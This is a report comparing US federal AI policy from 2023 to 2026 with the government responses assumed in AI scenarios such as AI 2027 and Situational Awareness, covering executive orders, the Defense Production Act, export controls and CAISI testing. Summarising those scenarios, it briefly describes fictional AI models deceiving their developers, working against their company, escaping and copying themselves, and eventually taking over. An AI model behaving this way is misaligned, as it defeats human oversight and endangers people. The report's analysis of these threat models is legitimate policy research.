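# US federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026 compared with what AI scenarios assumed

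## The scenarios, the federal tools and the terms of comparison

United States federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rests mostly on presidential orders, agency rules and government contracts rather than on statutes written specifically for AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and gave developers more freedom. By the summer of 2026 his administration had become more cautious, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats two presidential directives from that June as the turning point.

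Over the same years, several researchers published detailed scenarios of how AI far more powerful than existing systems might arrive within the decade. Each scenario has to assume whether the US government notices the technology and how it responds. Some of the dates in these scenarios have now passed, so readers can compare the imagined government response with the real one.

### Why a scenario needs a government

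A dated scenario is a story of how AI develops, told by month or year and offered as a plausible forecast. Unlike a forecast of a single quantity, such as the year in which AI first does some task, it has to describe both technical progress and what the people around it do. An essayist can call for tighter security at AI companies without saying who would enforce it, but a scenario writer has to decide how the government behaves. If a company in the story owns a model in February 2027 that can break into computer networks, the writer has to decide whether officials know about it that month and, if they do, whether they act or let the company carry on. Leaving the government out amounts to assuming that it does nothing.

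A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that any concrete scenario contains assumptions about who may decide, who can override whom and which parties will comply without enforcement, whether or not its author defends them.

The choice can change a scenario's ending. In *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, researchers discover that their company's AI has been lying to them, and the company must either press on or fall back on a weaker model. An oversight committee of AI company leaders and political figures decides, according to Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*. In the scenario's short version, if the committee races ahead, the government spreads the AI through the military and the AI eventually kills everyone. If the committee slows down, the government pools the leading projects' computing power, outside researchers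 join the safety work, and humanity survives under the rule of a small committee. The technology and the Chinese rival are the same in both cases until the decision.

In 2026 the group published another scenario, Plan A, which portrays the government differently from the earlier ones. The plan depends on a joint regulatory regime between the United States and China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

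### *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading US AI company, from mid-2025 onward. The authors say they aim to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year for the decisive advances, although their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests reading the scenario as a fast one, at roughly the 80th percentile.

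AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the part that follows, because it could extend trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores over those two years. White House decisions have no comparable trend to extend. The forecast of what the government would do drew instead on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which is a different and probably weaker kind of evidence.

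*Situational Awareness* is older than *AI 2027* and looser in form. It is more an argument than a story, and it dates its predictions by year rather than by month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, self-published the 165-page monograph (Fortune, 2025) online on June 4, 2024. He warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work that people do, could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that hardly anyone outside San Francisco had noticed. He also predicted "some form of government AGI project", which he calls the Project, by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

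### What the federal government can use

The president can issue an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies, without a vote in Congress. It takes effect on signature, and a later president can revoke it just as easily. An order does not by itself bind private companies. To affect them, the president must use a power already granted by statute or the government's position as a customer. The speed of signing can also be misleading, because agencies must then carry out the order. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early government access to new AI models. Officials finalized it in August, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not published it as of September 10.

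A national security memorandum is also a presidential directive, but it goes to defense, intelligence and related agencies, and part of it may be secret. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, Trump gave 15 senior officials 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others, and announced a classified annex. Such a document affects companies indirectly and places few requirements on those that don't sell to these agencies. Trump told agencies, for example, to write contract clauses that stop a supplier from disabling an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

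The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is much stronger. It lets the president demand information from companies and direct production for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the law's three surviving parts. Title I lets the president, without a new vote in Congress, require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies, which a firm can decline. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including voluntary agreements with industry. The president can delegate many of these powers to agencies.

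Congress let four of the seven original parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to use the DPA to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. Without the requisition power, a real president would probably have to stretch the meaning of Title I to do that, or ask Congress for a new law.

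Most of the DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse, though they can arguably still place rated orders under some old ones. Congress then extended the act to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap became law in early September.

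Export controls are the fastest binding tool. They require government permission before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department administers the controls that matter for AI, and for most of this period they concerned chips.

In June 2026 the government applied the idea to finished models. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that a June 12 directive told the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models anywhere in the world. The company received the directive on a Friday afternoon and took both models offline that day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted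 the restrictions on June 30.

Any agency with money to spend can offer a procurement contract, and a company takes on the terms only by signing. Reaching a signed contract can take months, but an agency can end one quickly, because federal agencies may terminate contracts for their own convenience even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. The government can also issue a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in federal contracts on security grounds. It also affects other contractors who use those products in government work.

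The last tool is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025. CAISI examines models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no power to seize a model or delay a release, and how fast it can work depends on when a company gives it access.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 kept pre-release testing voluntary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* stresses that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. Voluntary schemes can still influence developers. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), told developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access, and thought the framework could become the basis for firmer oversight.

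### Main federal actions, October 2023 to December 2026

The table follows the administration's own list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, for Trump's executive orders. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) |
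| January 13, 2025 | Commerce announces a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs an order on removing barriers to AI leadership |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the January chip rule |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames AISI as CAISI |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump releases the AI Action Plan and signs three AI orders |
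| November 24, 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission for AI in science |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| Early 2026 | The Department of War designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a national legislative framework |
| May 2026 | The Department of War announces classified-network agreements with eight AI companies |
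| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to models |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, replacing NSM-25 |
| June 12, 2026 | The government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls |
| June 30, 2026 | Commerce lifts those restrictions |
| August 2026 | Officials finalize the voluntary framework |
| September 2, 2026 | The stopgap spending law takes effect |
| December 11, 2026 | Stopgap funding ends; DPA expiry date in the Senate text |

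### How to compare a story with a record

Every scenario makes three assumptions about a government. Passivity is how far it leaves developers alone, awareness is what it knows about their models, and intervention is what it does to the developers or their models. These do not always change together. For example, the government in the February 2027 entry of *AI 2027* is well informed but still largely passive. The president learns what OpenBrain's new model can do and decides against any major step beyond extra security terms in a contract.

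The comparison covers five points for each assumption, beginning with direction (whether the government became more or less involved) and timing (when it did). Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows why these two need separate verdicts. It correctly predicted American limits on chip exports to China but placed them in mid-2024. As Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, they came in late 2022, more than a year earlier.

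The trigger is the event or capability that precedes a government action. The definition doesn't require the trigger to have caused the action, because officials often don't disclose their reasons. For example, Anthropic complained that the June 12 directive did not specify the national security concern behind it. In such cases, outsiders may be able to establish only the order of events.

The remaining two terms of comparison are the tool the government used and the actor, meaning the person or body that used it. If a scenario has the Pentagon tightening a contract and the Commerce Department instead issues an export directive, a loose scorer would call the forecast correct because both are interventions. But a company that had prepared for the scenario would have been watching the wrong department.

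This report tests each scenario only on events after its publication, since earlier events could have informed it. For *Situational Awareness*, the 2023 executive order counts as an input, while the memorandum of October 2024 and the revocation of the order in January 2025 are tests. *AI 2027* came out about ten weeks after the revocation, so it gets no credit for imagining a White House without Biden's order, and its tests begin with what the government did from April 2025 on. Its website now includes later notes, mostly about timelines, but this report judges the original text.

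As of December 2026, two of the forecasts have not come due. Alexander's summary has the US government waking up in early 2027, and Aschenbrenner gave the Project until 2028. The record can show that Washington moved earlier than a scenario said, or by another route, but it cannot yet show that a step forecast for 2027 failed to happen.

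## What the scenarios expected Washington to do

The government in *AI 2027* deals almost entirely with one company, OpenBrain, and mostly through one contract. Officials learn about each new model early, usually because the company tells them, and they respond by asking for tighter security while the research continues. They start helping to run the company only in October 2027, after a leak to the press.

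### A contract, a briefing and a theft

AI 2027 gives officials little to do before late 2026. In late 2025, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is good at hacking and could help terrorists design biological weapons. The company reassures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests, and the scenario mentions no official who checks this.

In AI 2027, the Department of Defense "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly" in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research, though its own procurement process slows the work down. "Quietly" here means that the company announces the contract but doesn't draw attention to it. A footnote specifies an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which avoids many ordinary procurement rules, with a DX rating, which gives it high priority among defense orders. AI 2027 is "not at all confident" in this choice and makes it only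 to be concrete, so a wrong guess about the type of contract should count for little.

The current web version of *AI 2027* instead says that the department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" its contracting, which is consistent with the Pentagon already having some direct contracts. The original wording implies that such contracts were new in late 2026, which is the claim to test.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027. The model triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research and might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain keeps it in-house. About 250 people know what it can do, not counting Chinese spies, and 50 of them are federal officials. AI 2027 assigns these officials to agencies: 15 to the White House, ten each to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and only five to the AI Safety Institute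 (now CAISI), which was set up to evaluate AI models.

In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the institute. It does so out of self-interest, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now" and might be displeased to find out by itself. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop the company. The White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, assisting with security, preempting state laws (displacing them with federal ones) and perhaps slowing down competitors.

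AI 2027 mentions no legal duty to report a new model, so officials know about Agent-2 because OpenBrain thinks telling them is the better bet. A company that feared the White House more, or needed it less, might decide not to tell them.

Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. AI moves from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities. First place always goes to the current crisis, such as a new war in the Middle East or an arms buildup around Taiwan.

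In AI 2027, someone in the cabinet mentions nationalizing OpenBrain, and others call the idea premature. A staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," and settles for the extra security terms. AI 2027 gives no other reason for his restraint, so this part of the forecast depends heavily on who is advising the president at the time.

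China then steals Agent-2's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The White House responds more strongly than it did to the briefing, adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. The president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power into a hardened zone. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. But the new personnel are there to prevent another theft, and OpenBrain builds Agent-3 within weeks.

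### Clearances, rivals and contingency plans

In AI 2027, the president and his advisers have seen an early version of the AI model Agent-3 by May 2027. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what that means. Most other people, including most government employees, still underestimate the pace of AI progress, partly because few have access to the newest models and it sounds like science fiction.

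In AI 2027, OpenBrain's defense contract requires everyone working on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly. Some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence or their jobs, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. The departures do little harm to OpenBrain because AI does much of the work. But the policy does not stop leaks. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps passing secrets to Beijing, and five months later a whistleblower goes to the press.

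America's allies know even less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outside users, so the agreement doesn't cover Agent-3, which works only inside the company. The European Union is also behind because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there.

In July the trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They see that they are losing and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late, because OpenBrain has enough support from the president. In this passage, the demand for binding rules comes from competitors with a commercial reason to want them, and only after they have fallen behind.

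OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. Outside evaluators get it a week before release. One of them retrains it on published biological weapons data and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly effective instructions. The model resists jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into ignoring its restrictions) as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers, but China had stolen the weights of an earlier model that February. The government believes that terrorists who obtained Agent-3-mini's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. The scenario describes no attempt by officials to delay the release.

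In August, officials in Washington start to take AI more seriously because AI systems are visibly doing most of the work of AI research. A twofold or threefold speedup had been easy to dismiss as the equivalent of hiring good assistants. Defense officials now ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and the president wonders whether the systems are on America's side. The White House knows that the public dislikes AI but believes the US would lose catastrophically to China if it stopped. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, tightens chip export controls and orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections. It also wiretaps the company's employees and catches the last spy. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access to Agent-3.

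One of several contingency plans from the same month would use the Defense Production Act against trailing companies to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 says in a footnote that resistance from the other chief executives would create "a huge political and legal nightmare", and suggests that the government might buy them off. This happens in the slowdown ending. In November 2027 the president effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept token payments and file no lawsuits in return for places in the merged organization. The assumption to test is therefore that the government would use the act as cover for a deal with the companies, rather than seize their computing power against their will.

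The Pentagon also prepares a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centers. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats think about an AI arms control treaty, but officials prefer to extend America's lead.

### The leak and the Oversight Committee

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo arguing that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the company's alignment team, the researchers who try to make the models follow human intentions. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Yet Congress passes no law regulating the developers. In the slowdown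 ending, it approves a few payments to displaced workers, like those made during the COVID pandemic.

In AI 2027, the White House comes to worry that the AI may be misaligned, that a private company is gaining too much power, and that people are losing jobs. It expands its contract with OpenBrain, the fictional company building the AI, to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees. According to a footnote, this amends their 2026 agreement. Officials also consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back off when employees protest.

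By this point the government has used the same contract for February's security terms, May's clearances and October's shared control. This is plausible as bureaucratic habit, since amending an agreement is easier than passing a statute. But a contract needs two willing parties, and the scenario depends on OpenBrain accepting harsher terms each time. AI 2027 gives the same reason as in February, that the company needs the White House's goodwill. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 strained that kind of relationship.

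In both endings of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 on Agent-4, in one to keep using it and in the other to slow down. Two members changing sides determines whether humanity goes extinct or survives. AI 2027 evidently takes no firm view on what such a committee would decide, so neither vote should count as a forecast.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the state to go much further. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the mood in Washington will turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that the Project could be under way by late 2026. He says he is describing what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it.

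His account starts with a spreading consensus. By 2025 or 2026, he expects AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion in yearly revenue. By 2027 or 2028, it begins to automate software engineering and other office work widely. He expects the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" along the way, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports his warning that, without better barriers, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by about mid-2026.

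Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late and then all at once, as it did with COVID and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020, almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously. A few weeks later, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Mobilizing for the bomb took longer. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939 and led to an advisory committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. A British report concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored it for months. The full effort began that December. Both examples support his view, but the government eventually mobilized in each, so they don't show how often it fails to.

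Aschenbrenner's first argument against leaving a startup in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, concerns who would command it. He expects superintelligence to be, at least initially, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and he compares leaving it with a company to giving a chief executive the nuclear button. He says such an executive might even be able to overthrow the government. Constitutions, courts and military traditions have restrained the state's power for centuries, he argues, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

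His second argument is security, which he thinks might be enough by itself. A private firm probably cannot withstand all-out Chinese espionage. Protecting model weights would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and physical defense of the data centers, and only the government can provide some of these.

On safety, he argues that competition could push every company to race through the most dangerous period, even if each would prefer to slow down. He considers ordinary regulation suitable only if AI develops more slowly. In the year he imagines, someone may have to decide within days whether to delay a training run for three months because of ambiguous warning signs, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model. He isn't confident that the government would handle this well, but he trusts it more than competing startups. Finally, he argues that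 only a state could build an alliance of democracies and stop hostile countries from developing their own superintelligence.

In Aschenbrenner's main version, the Project is a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It need not involve literal nationalization, and the companies join more or less "voluntarily". A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. Congress supplies trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. He concedes in a footnote that even this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

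Aschenbrenner claims that a government project will happen, but his reasons of command, security, safety and diplomacy only support the claim that one might be needed. For it to happen, officials must also reach his conclusion and act on it. He says he is sure that people in Washington will see things this way once superintelligence is plainly a matter of national security. But nothing in his chapter rules out what happens in *AI 2027*, where the president has much of the same information in February 2027, hears the case for nationalization and turns it down on the advice of businessmen.

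The two forecasts converge later. The November 2027 merger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which the scenario calls "soft nationalization", is much like the Project and falls within Aschenbrenner's window. The forecasts differ mainly on how much it takes to get a president to act. Aschenbrenner thinks frightening demonstrations and Chinese infiltration are probably enough. *AI 2027* adds a public scandal and an AI caught deceiving its makers, and even then only one of its two endings has a merger.

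### The 2021 scenario and its missing government

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, contains little of this detail. He wrote it one year at a time, treating each year as given before writing the next, a method he described again to Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The scenario's 2024 chip battle also involves tariffs, and it hardly slows hardware progress. By 2026 various countries have rules against AI propaganda, but the rules are patchy and often poorly enforced. Many Western governments, including the US government, are "gears-locked" because years of automated propaganda and censorship have shaped the politicians themselves.

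In Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like," no company briefs the White House, no agency tests a model, and nobody proposes nationalization. This is partly because the AI he describes in 2026 consists of assistants, game-playing companions and persuasive chatbots, with no sudden leap in hacking that would bring in the Pentagon. The story also stops before AI takes over. Kokotajlo had an unfinished draft of 2027 that included the takeover, but he found it difficult to write and published the earlier years first. The scenario therefore shouldn't be read as a prediction that Washington would ignore dangerous AI.

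The two scenarios explain government passivity differently. In 2021 Kokotajlo imagined politicians too polarized to act, while in 2025 he and his co-authors imagined a president who could act and had the options on paper but preferred not to.

### Hacking before biology

Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (April 2025) that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. He was giving his own opinion, not the team's. He reasoned that AI was already improving especially fast at coding, that hackers need no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI mastered cyberwarfare.

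He thought this would lead governments to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train them to hack. He also thought people who wanted to pause AI would lose the argument, because no one would want to let China's automated hackers get ahead. He expected the government to stop short of fully nationalizing the companies but to watch them closely because of what their products can do, as security services watch uranium miners and Middle Eastern fertilizer factories.

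Alexander also saw a benefit. If hacking forces governments to confront AI security first, they may already have some kind of regulatory framework when models learn to make biological weapons. This is more hopeful than the scenario he helped to write, where five months separate the hacking briefing from the biological findings on Agent-3-mini and no framework delays the release. Elsewhere in his essay, though, he doubts that there will be time for safety legislation and expects the outcome to depend on a handful of company insiders. The two claims are consistent only if the framework comes from the executive branch. He mentions that the national security state could object to a reckless company, but adds that this doesn't seem like the sort of thing it would do.

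### A wise government by stipulation

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to its announcement. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

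In this scenario, a series of "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's Mythos models, convinces Washington that events are getting out of control, but analysts keep warning that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. A wise president therefore proposes joint regulation, and China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The two governments allow chip sales only to licensed customers, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. Existing companies continue to train the models, under a capability limit that both countries raise together.

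The premise is that American officials understand the danger and use their power well, whereas the earlier scenarios tried to predict how officials would act. China's consent is still a forecast, and the authors spent much of their effort defending it. Alexander himself doubts that the real government could manage anything similar in a fast takeoff, writing that even a "nimble and competent" government would have trouble, "let alone our government".

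A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that politicians reason differently from policy analysts, and that the scenarios being considered leave out a US government takeover of the AI companies, although the government has strong political motives for one. This objection would be decisive against a prediction but has less force against a recommendation. It still matters, because a plan that needs private developers to keep operating under joint rules has to work even if the president would prefer the government to own them.

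Plan A has readers who could act on it. Semafor reported it as advocacy for a temporary pause in frontier research, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, named Vice President JD Vance as a reader of *AI 2027* when introducing its interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This also makes *AI 2027* harder to score, because if senior officials have read a forecast of their own behavior, the forecast may have contributed to a later match.

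### Nine assumptions to check

The list below leaves out Plan A, because it is advice, and the chip battle in the 2021 scenario, because its outcome was known before the later scenarios appeared. Items 1 to 8 come from *AI 2027* and item 9 from *Situational Awareness*. Alexander's essay supports item 3 but gives no date.

1. Intervention, late 2026: the Defense Department begins contracting directly with the leading AI company for cyber work, data analysis and research. The trigger is the growing usefulness of AI agents, without any single alarm.
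2. Awareness, January to February 2027: a few dozen officials learn what the most capable unreleased model can do. The trigger is the company's own decision to brief them.
3. Awareness, February 2027: hacking is the ability that makes AI a top priority for the administration. The trigger is a model nearly as good as the best human hackers, running in thousands of copies.
4. Passivity, February 2027: the president considers nationalization and rejects it. The trigger for the discussion is the same briefing, and tech industry advisers decide the matter.
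5. Intervention, February to May 2027: the government places security personnel inside the company and requires clearances for its staff. The trigger is China's theft of model weights.
6. Passivity, July 2027: trailing companies ask for binding rules and the White House does not impose them. The trigger for the request is the leader's growing advantage.
7. Intervention, August 2027: the White House tightens chip export controls and plans to use the Defense Production Act to concentrate computing power in one company. The trigger is AI's dominance of AI research, together with fear of China.
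8. Intervention, October 2027: the government gains a share in managing the leading company by amending a contract, while Congress issues subpoenas but passes no law regulating developers. The trigger is a leaked memo about a misaligned model.
9. Intervention, late 2026 to 2028: the government and the leading companies form a joint AGI project, with trillions of dollars from Congress. The trigger is a consensus that AGI is near, probably sharpened by a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese infiltration.

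## The 2023 executive order and the 2024 national security memorandum

Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Under it, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were building the most powerful models. The survey had already gone out when Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that hardly anyone outside San Francisco had noticed how close AGI might be. Less than five months after his essay, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. The officials who drafted the two documents had a fairly detailed idea of what could go wrong but few means of preventing it.

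### The promises of July 2023

The administration began by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies then requested a second meeting about cybersecurity threats. On July 21 those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection, made public promises, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

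The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They would guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders, share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. They also promised ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks. The White House announced no penalty for breaking a promise and no minimum amount of testing, but it said it was preparing an executive order.

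### What companies had to report

Most of Biden's order deals with other matters, including workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The duty on developers is in section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) and concerns "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

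He gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, so OpenBrain's assurance in *AI 2027* that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests would not have exempted the company from reporting.

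Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Companies that were developing such models, or showed an intent to, had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and possessed the model weights and how they secured the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and any steps they had taken in response.

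The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Biden did not order companies to run the tests, so a developer that had tested nothing would have had little to disclose before the guidance came out.

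The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. He relied on emergency economic powers for the cloud rules instead of the DPA.

Developers had to start reporting when they planned a training run, so the requirement would have covered a model that a company never intended to release. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reveals Agent-2 by choice. While the order was in force, a real company in OpenBrain's position would have been legally required to tell the Commerce Department about the model.

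Biden did not require a license to train or release a model, set a safety standard that models had to meet, or create a procedure for delaying a release. If a company had reported that its new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, officials could have asked more questions, warned other agencies and urged the company to wait. They would have needed some other legal power to block the release.

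### A training run measured against the threshold

Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, Biden applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. He based the threshold on computing power because a developer knows before training how much it will use, but discovers many of a model's abilities only afterward. The duty also covered any computing cluster that was housed in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

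Suppose a company trains a general model on 20,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the maximum on average. Together they perform

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second.

A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds and uses about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 62% of the model threshold, so the company would not have to report the model. The run would cross the threshold after about 145 days. The company would not have to report the cluster in either case, because the cluster's theoretical maximum of 2 × 10^19 operations per second is a fifth of the cluster threshold. With 100,000 of the same chips, the company would reach the cluster threshold, and the run would cross the model threshold in 29 days. A model trained mainly on biological sequences would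 cross its own, lower threshold on the original 20,000 chips in about three and a half hours.

The example also shows the weakness of the method, because a company that found a way to train an equally capable and dangerous model with half the computing power could stay below the threshold. Biden told Commerce to update the conditions regularly, which would have helped only if officials kept up with the industry. Commerce judged in September 2024 that the initial threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", according to the Federal Register (2024), so the duty was aimed mainly at models that did not exist yet.

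### The AI Safety Institute and its first agreements

Officials who receive test results need people who can judge those results. On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), now called CAISI. Its tasks included developing standards for testing models and ways to evaluate risks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The administration placed it inside NIST, which writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. A year later, the Department of Commerce reported that it had staffed the institute and assembled a consortium of about 280 members.

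AISI signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29, 2024. Each company agreed to a framework that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Direct access was an advance on the survey because evaluators could run their own tests instead of relying on what a company had tested and chosen to report.

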